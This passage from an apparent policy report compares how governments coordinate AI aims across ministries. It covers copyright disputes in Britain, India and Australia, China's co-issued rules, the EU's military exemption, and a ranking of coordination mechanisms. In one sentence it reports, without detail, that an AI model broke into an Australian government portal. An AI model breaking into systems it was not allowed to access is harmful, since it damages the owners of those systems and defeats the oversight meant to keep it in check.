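
Climate officials can compare policies across sectors in tonnes of carbon. If a government approves a new runway, they can estimate the extra emissions and work out how much other sectors must cut to stay within the carbon budget. AI safety has no comparable unit. If a defence ministry skips a test of its targeting software, extra tests of the health ministry's scan-reading software don't make up for it.

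Adoption is much easier to measure than safety. Governments already publish the share of firms that use AI, and China has set percentage targets. Numerical duties on ministries, or a delivery unit with a monthly chart, would therefore probably push adoption harder than safety, since nobody can count the accidents that were prevented. Governments could measure some things related to safety, such as the share of public systems that officials tested before use or the number of days between an incident and its report. But ministries would learn to meet such measures on paper, much as applicants for regional funding learned to tick the environmental box on their forms.

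The timetable does not transfer to AI either. A limit set 12 years ahead gives power companies time to plan, but nobody in 2014 could have written a sensible AI target for 2026. A lasting AI law would do better to specify who must assess a decision, who must publish the assessment, and by when ministers must reply. Procedures like these did fairly well in Runhaar and colleagues' cases, and they don't need a common measure. A publication deadline is weak on its own, as the British copyright report showed.

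The Irish wording would be useful for AI only if the plan were precise enough for a decision to be inconsistent with it, for example by saying which systems need testing and which ministry must test them. A promise of "trustworthy AI" is too vague, because hardly any decision is inconsistent with it and a ministry can describe most of what it already does as support for it, as governments did with the development goals.

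Creating an AI ministry has the same reorganisation costs as creating any other, but the benefits are less certain. Dunlop, arguing for a single department, calls AI "an expansive and ill-defined policy area". The lack of a clear definition also makes it hard to decide what belongs in the department, and a boundary that made sense before chatbots might not suit software agents that spend money. A government could pay for the merger and have to redraw the boundary soon afterwards.

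An independent monitor like the Climate Change Committee, which examines the government's own actions, may be the most promising part of the climate model to copy. AI safety institutes do not yet fill this role because they test companies' models. The committee's reports are effective because politicians on all sides accept their evidence. A similar body for AI would have to report to parliament on ministries, including those that want to adopt AI quickly, and would need access to their records. Defence and intelligence agencies would resist most strongly, and parliament would probably see only part of the monitor's findings about them.

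## Which coordination mechanisms worked in the AI cases

In climate policy, ministries tended to respect a shared goal when ignoring it had consequences for them. Few governments have attached any such consequences to an AI goal, and they have settled only two of the twelve conflicts in the table, in China and Japan.

A conflict is "settled" if it meets all three conditions of the case test, and "suppressed" if an office kept it off the agenda without resolving it.

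| Case and stated aim | Agency that stood in the way | Power | Effect on the aim | Mechanism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: wider use of AI | Data protection authority | EU privacy law | No ChatGPT for about four weeks | None | Open |
| Britain: training AI models at home | Culture department, with allies in Parliament | None of its own; the old Copyright Act stayed in force | Large developers train abroad | Lead ministry, then statutory deadline | Open |
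| Britain: law on the most powerful models | Technology department, which also courted investors | Control of the drafting | No bill by December 2026 | Lead ministry, then centre of government | Suppressed |
| US: wider federal use of AI | Defense Department, then the president | Procurement laws of 2010 and 2018 | Agencies lost Claude | Courts | Open |
| US: keeping advanced chips from China | Commerce Department | Export licensing and publication | Curbs waited about six months | Interdepartmental committee, president | Suppressed, then partly settled |
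| China: leading in AI by 2030 | Internet regulator | Content regulation | A draft that no chatbot could meet | Co-issued rules | Settled |
| Japan: copying for data analysis | Culture agency, which hardly resisted | Copyright Act | Little; parliament changed the Act in 2018 | Headquarters under the prime minister | Settled |
| South Korea: copyright exception by mid-2026 | Culture ministry | Copyright Act | No exception | Committee under the president | Open |
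| Australia: mandatory AI guardrails | Productivity Commission | Advice only | Government shelved them in 2025 | Lead ministry | Ended by dropping the main safety instrument |
| Australia: AI training at home | Attorney-General's Department | Copyright Act | Government ruled out an exception | Office of AI, from July 2026 | Open |
| India: data for Indian AI models | Industry department | Copyright Act | No new law yet | Joint committee, then a ministerial group | Open |
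| EU: safety rules for AI | National defence and security ministries | EU treaty | Military AI falls outside the AI Act | Exemption | Ended by narrowing the aim |

China's settlement reconciled chatbots with censorship, and Japan's reconciled data analysis with copyright. Neither was meant to prevent serious harm from AI. Governments postponed safety measures in Britain, shelved them in Australia and narrowed them in the EU. Australia has since announced new duties for frontier developers, but only after an AI model had broken into a government portal.

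Some of these labels are debatable. Japan had little conflict to settle in 2018, so it succeeded mostly by acting early. British copyright could almost be labelled a dropped aim, because the government told the Lords committee in May 2026 that it had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*. The table lists it as open because ministers still say they want both AI training and payment for creators.

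### India's copyright compromise

India's technology ministry and the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), the part of the commerce ministry in charge of copyright, have publicly backed the same plan. Their British counterparts never did this for a plan that gave something to both sides. DPIIT formed a committee on AI and copyright in April 2025, and Mondaq's *Exploring the DPIIT's Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* describes the working paper that followed on 8 December.

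The committee proposed a mandatory blanket licence that would let developers train on any work they had accessed lawfully. Owners could not refuse but would receive royalties through a new collecting body. The committee rejected free exceptions for text and data mining, according to *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk.

Storyboard18's *MeitY backs DPIIT’s hybrid framework on use of copyrighted content* (2025) reports that the technology ministry endorsed the plan on the main condition that developers owe nothing until their revenue passes a minimum, so that start-ups do not pay before they earn. The ministry also warned that an unclear royalty formula would cause disputes. For example, with a minimum of 100 million rupees a year and a 1 per cent royalty, a developer earning 500 million would owe 5 million if the royalty covered all its revenue,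 or 4 million if it covered only the part above the minimum. If a tenth of its revenue came from the trained model, it could argue that only that 50 million counted and that it owed nothing.

India's plan gives developers access without negotiation and pays owners, who lose the right to refuse. British creators had demanded both control and payment. The plan is roughly the arrangement Scharpf and Mohr found promising, in which a small group agrees on a solution and compensates those outside it. But compensation works only if the losers want money. Australia's prime minister has promised artists control as well as payment, so his government could not adopt the Indian plan without breaking that promise. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, dissented for the opposite reason and wanted an exception with an opt-out.

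The agreement has not become law. According to Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights*, the committee was to publish a second paper, on whether AI-generated works can have copyright, about two months after the first. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the committee had gone quiet and had not prepared the paper.

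Meanwhile, a court had weakened the case for the compromise. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI for training on its articles. On 24 July the Delhi High Court refused to grant an injunction against OpenAI while the lawsuit continues. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports Justice Amit Bansal's provisional view that the training was fair dealing under existing law and so not an infringement. The committee had left that question open. If the court upholds this view after a full trial, developers will have little reason to accept a royalty for training that the law already lets them do for free.

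### The AI Governance and Economic Group

On 13 April 2026, four months after the copyright paper, the technology ministry announced the AI Governance and Economic Group, a ministerial body to coordinate AI policy. Its chair, Ashwini Vaishnaw, is minister for electronics and information technology, railways, and information and broadcasting. According to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the group's members include the government's chief scientific and economic advisers, senior officials for telecoms, economic affairs and science, and a representative of the National Security Council's staff. The group is to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", study the effects on jobs and draw up a ten-year plan.

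The sorting could be useful, since a ministry that wanted to deploy something marked "defer" would at least have to explain why. But nothing published about the group suggests that it can enforce the labels.

The group's membership has a larger gap. Construction World's *Government Constitutes AI Governance And Economic Group* describes the group as a way to align regulators as well as ministries, but Nadkarni notes that it leaves out the central bank and the regulators for securities, competition, telecoms and data protection. IndiaAI's official account, *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*, presents this as a strength because regulators keep their own roles while the group supplies "policy coherence". But an independent regulator caused the Italian conflict, and if India's data protection board blocked a chatbot, no one in the group would have taken part in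 the decision.

The lead minister also chairs the committee, so the technology ministry would be judging its own disputes with other ministries. DPIIT is not on Nadkarni's list, although the vice-chair, Jitin Prasada, is a junior minister in both the technology and commerce ministries. The copyright agreement predates the group, which has not visibly revived it. The technology ministry has delays of its own. In October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, but Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that it was still not out.

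### Exempting defence from the safety rules

The EU took a simpler approach to conflict with defence ministries. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. The EU treaty leaves national security to each member state, so the exclusion partly reflects the limits of what the EU may regulate. For example, the Act does not apply to software that picks out people in drone images if a company sells it to an army, but it does apply if a mountain rescue service buys the same software.

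There are decent reasons for an exemption. A civilian inspector may lack the clearance to examine a secret system, and armed forces have their own procedures for reviewing new weapons. Governments would probably also have fought harder against the Act if it had covered their armies, and a law that protects job applicants and hospital patients is better than none. South Korea's AI Basic Act makes a similar exemption.

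But the exemption ends the conflict by giving up the safety aim in an area where mistakes can kill people. The policy then looks coherent because its aim is narrower, as EU energy policy did when it stopped counting biodiversity. Ministries can also still disagree about where the exemption ends, and the ministry that wants it is usually the one that says what national security requires. That term can be stretched a long way, as when Pentagon officials called Anthropic a national security threat during a dispute over contract terms.

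China's 2023 rules contain a milder version, exempting AI that companies do not offer to the public. So some of China's success at coordination came from agreeing on what not to regulate.

An exemption would do less harm if it expired. A law could exclude military AI for three years, then apply in full unless the defence ministry had adopted its own testing rules and shown them to a parliamentary committee with security clearance. The ministry would then have a reason to write the rules, because it would otherwise lose the exemption. None of these governments has tried this, and in the EU it would have to be done through national law.

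### When agencies undercut AI aims

One plausible condition is that the agency has powers under an older statute or controls purchasing. Most cases in the table fit. Australia's guardrails fit worst, because the Productivity Commission could only give advice and the industry department shelved its own proposal. Britain's culture department had no blocking power either, but the old Copyright Act had the effect of a block without anyone having to use it.

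The different outcomes of South Korea's privacy and copyright exceptions suggest that organised interest groups matter a great deal to culture and industry agencies. The Pentagon fits this pattern least, because it was the customer and needed no lobby. The trade associations that spoke up in the Pentagon dispute were worried about harm to their own members.

AI goals without legal force usually lose to laws, but China's 2030 goal was an exception. It was a plan, not a statute, yet the economic ministries got the internet regulator's draft rewritten in three months. South Korea's general AI law does have legal force, but it gives way to the Copyright Act.

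The last possible explanation for failed coordination is that nobody with authority over both sides has to decide. Britain's copyright dispute fits this well, since the statute required only a report, not a decision. American chip policy fits worst, because the president reportedly approved the curbs and the Commerce Department still did not publish them. So coordination requires both that somebody has to decide and that somebody other than the losing side can carry out the decision.

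Which side benefits from delay is a somewhat better predictor of the outcomes. Creators in Britain, South Korea and Australia have kept existing copyright law, which benefits them, and developers have kept Japan's for the same reason. Officials who worried about investment gained from having no British safety bill and no Australian guardrails, and chip sellers gained while the American curbs remained unpublished. The Pentagon and the Italian authority are exceptions because both had powers to change the situation in days. China's regulator is another because it compromised when it could have kept blocking chatbots.

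That pattern is easy to find in hindsight, so India is a fairer test because the outcome there is still unknown. Since the Delhi ruling, developers have benefited from delay, so the royalty plan should stall unless a higher court disagrees or the government sets a date for a bill. If parliament passes the plan anyway in the next year or so, with the ruling still standing, the explanation is weaker than it looks.

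### The mechanisms in order of evidence

| Rank | Mechanism | Best result in the AI cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Co-issued rules | Seven Chinese agencies have followed one text since 2023 | One country, and no signatory whose main job was preventing accidents |
| 2 | Courts | Civilian US agencies may use Claude again | Somebody must sue, and courts can disagree |
| 3 | Statutory reporting deadline | Britain assessed all four copyright options on time | No duty to choose one |
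| 4 | Ministerial committees | American officials agreed on chip curbs | The agreement waited for one department to publish it |
| 5 | Unit at the centre of government | One British minister spoke for work in 18 departments | Only months old |
| 6 | Single lead ministry | Britain's AI Security Institute | Kept disagreements out of sight |

Co-issued rules come first because they are the only mechanism here that plausibly settled an open conflict. The evidence is a single case in China, where a weak economy was also pushing the regulator in the same direction. Signing together is not enough unless the text binds the signatories. British departments jointly signed a copyright consultation and South Korean ministries jointly presented a guide, but neither document committed them to a new rule.

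Government offices can also share control of an institution instead of a document. France created an AI testing institute, INESIA, in February 2025. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat runs it with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026, *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy*). If the economy ministry wanted to play down a bad test result, the secretariat would also know the result. The American testing centre answers only to the commerce secretary, who also promotes sales of the technology. Heijmans and colleagues think it is too early to evaluate such arrangements.

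Courts rank second because they quickly changed what agencies did. They are less dependable at weighing one public aim against another. The Delhi judge counted the harm to ChatGPT's Indian users and to Indian developers, whereas the D.C. Circuit had left other agencies' losses out of its comparison in April. A court in India also went against a compromise that two ministries had already reached.

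Legal deadlines seem to get documents written, and they are easy to add. Britain's technology department met the legal deadline for its copyright report. The government had also planned a consultation on digital replicas for summer 2026, but it had no legal duty to hold one, and Dinenage's committee was still waiting for it in October. India's second copyright paper had no legal deadline either and was eight months late at last count. The comparison is rough, because abolishing the technology department would have delayed anything due that summer.

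This mechanism does not require ministers to choose. A stronger version would set a default that applies if they don't. In Britain, for example, one of the four copyright options could take effect automatically after a year, which would end the advantage of waiting. But Parliament would have to be confident about which option to make the default, and deciding that would reopen most of the original argument.

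Ministerial committees rank below deadlines because their decisions often depend on other bodies. South Korea's committee asked for a copyright exception and did not get one. India's group is too new to judge. Japan's intellectual property headquarters did better, but it was dealing with a ministry that had little reason to resist. Britain's new AI Cabinet Committee could rank higher if it imposes a decision on a department against that department's interests.

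Units at the centre of government have even less of a track record, and they cannot direct independent regulators either. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* found that many regulators deal with AI harms in Britain but no single body coordinates them, so some people who are harmed cannot get redress. A taskforce for growth and public services was not designed to fix these problems.

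The lead ministry ranks last, even though it is the most common arrangement and May, Sapotichne and Workman found more coherence where American lead agencies were more involved. Britain's technology department and the US Commerce Department each had two competing aims and put off choosing between them. Denmark may be a better example. In 2022 it merged digital tasks from three other ministries into a Ministry of Digitalisation, which wrote the country's AI strategy two years later, according to Heijmans and colleagues. It is unknown whether the merger prevented any conflicts.

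Outside events also helped produce these outcomes. The American chip rule came after a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive, and Australia's new duties came after the break-in. A coordination mechanism in place at the time can therefore look more effective than it was.

### Conflicts that nobody hears about

Conflicts that officials settle quietly rarely become cases, and this distorts the ranking because some mechanisms leave more traces than others.

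The public record can make a less successful coordination mechanism look better than a more successful one. Suppose a lead ministry handles twenty disputes. It settles eighteen in ordinary meetings, keeps one unresolved dispute out of public view, and fails to settle another that reaches the newspapers. Outsiders see only that last failure. Now suppose a group of agencies tries to write ten joint rules, abandons eight and publishes two. Outsiders see only the two successes, even though the group completed 20 per cent of its rules while the ministry settled 90 per cent of its disputes. Courts leave the fullest record, since every lawsuit produces documents, so their influence is easy to overstate.

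The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore its least certain parts. Co-issuance probably deserves somewhat less credit than its rank suggests, and lead ministries somewhat more. China's general AI law may even be delayed because a joint text of this kind failed, though outsiders cannot tell.

The same problem affects the conditions for conflict. If AI aims lack legal force almost everywhere, they will usually lack it whether ministries clashed or got along. Showing that a condition matters would require comparison with cases where nothing went wrong, and those are hard to recognise. Canada's 50-page AI strategy, published in 2026, does not contain the word "copyright", although the country's AI minister had promised to address the subject, according to Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'*. A reader could not tell from the strategy alone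 whether the departments had agreed, were still arguing or had never discussed the subject.

A better sample would start from a list that existed before anyone knew the results. South Korea's action plan is a good candidate because it gives each recommendation a deadline and names the ministries responsible. A researcher could follow every recommendation, including the routine ones, and record which ministries objected, what happened next and who had to decide. The American auditors' list of government-wide AI requirements would allow a similar study. Either study would need interviews as well as documents.
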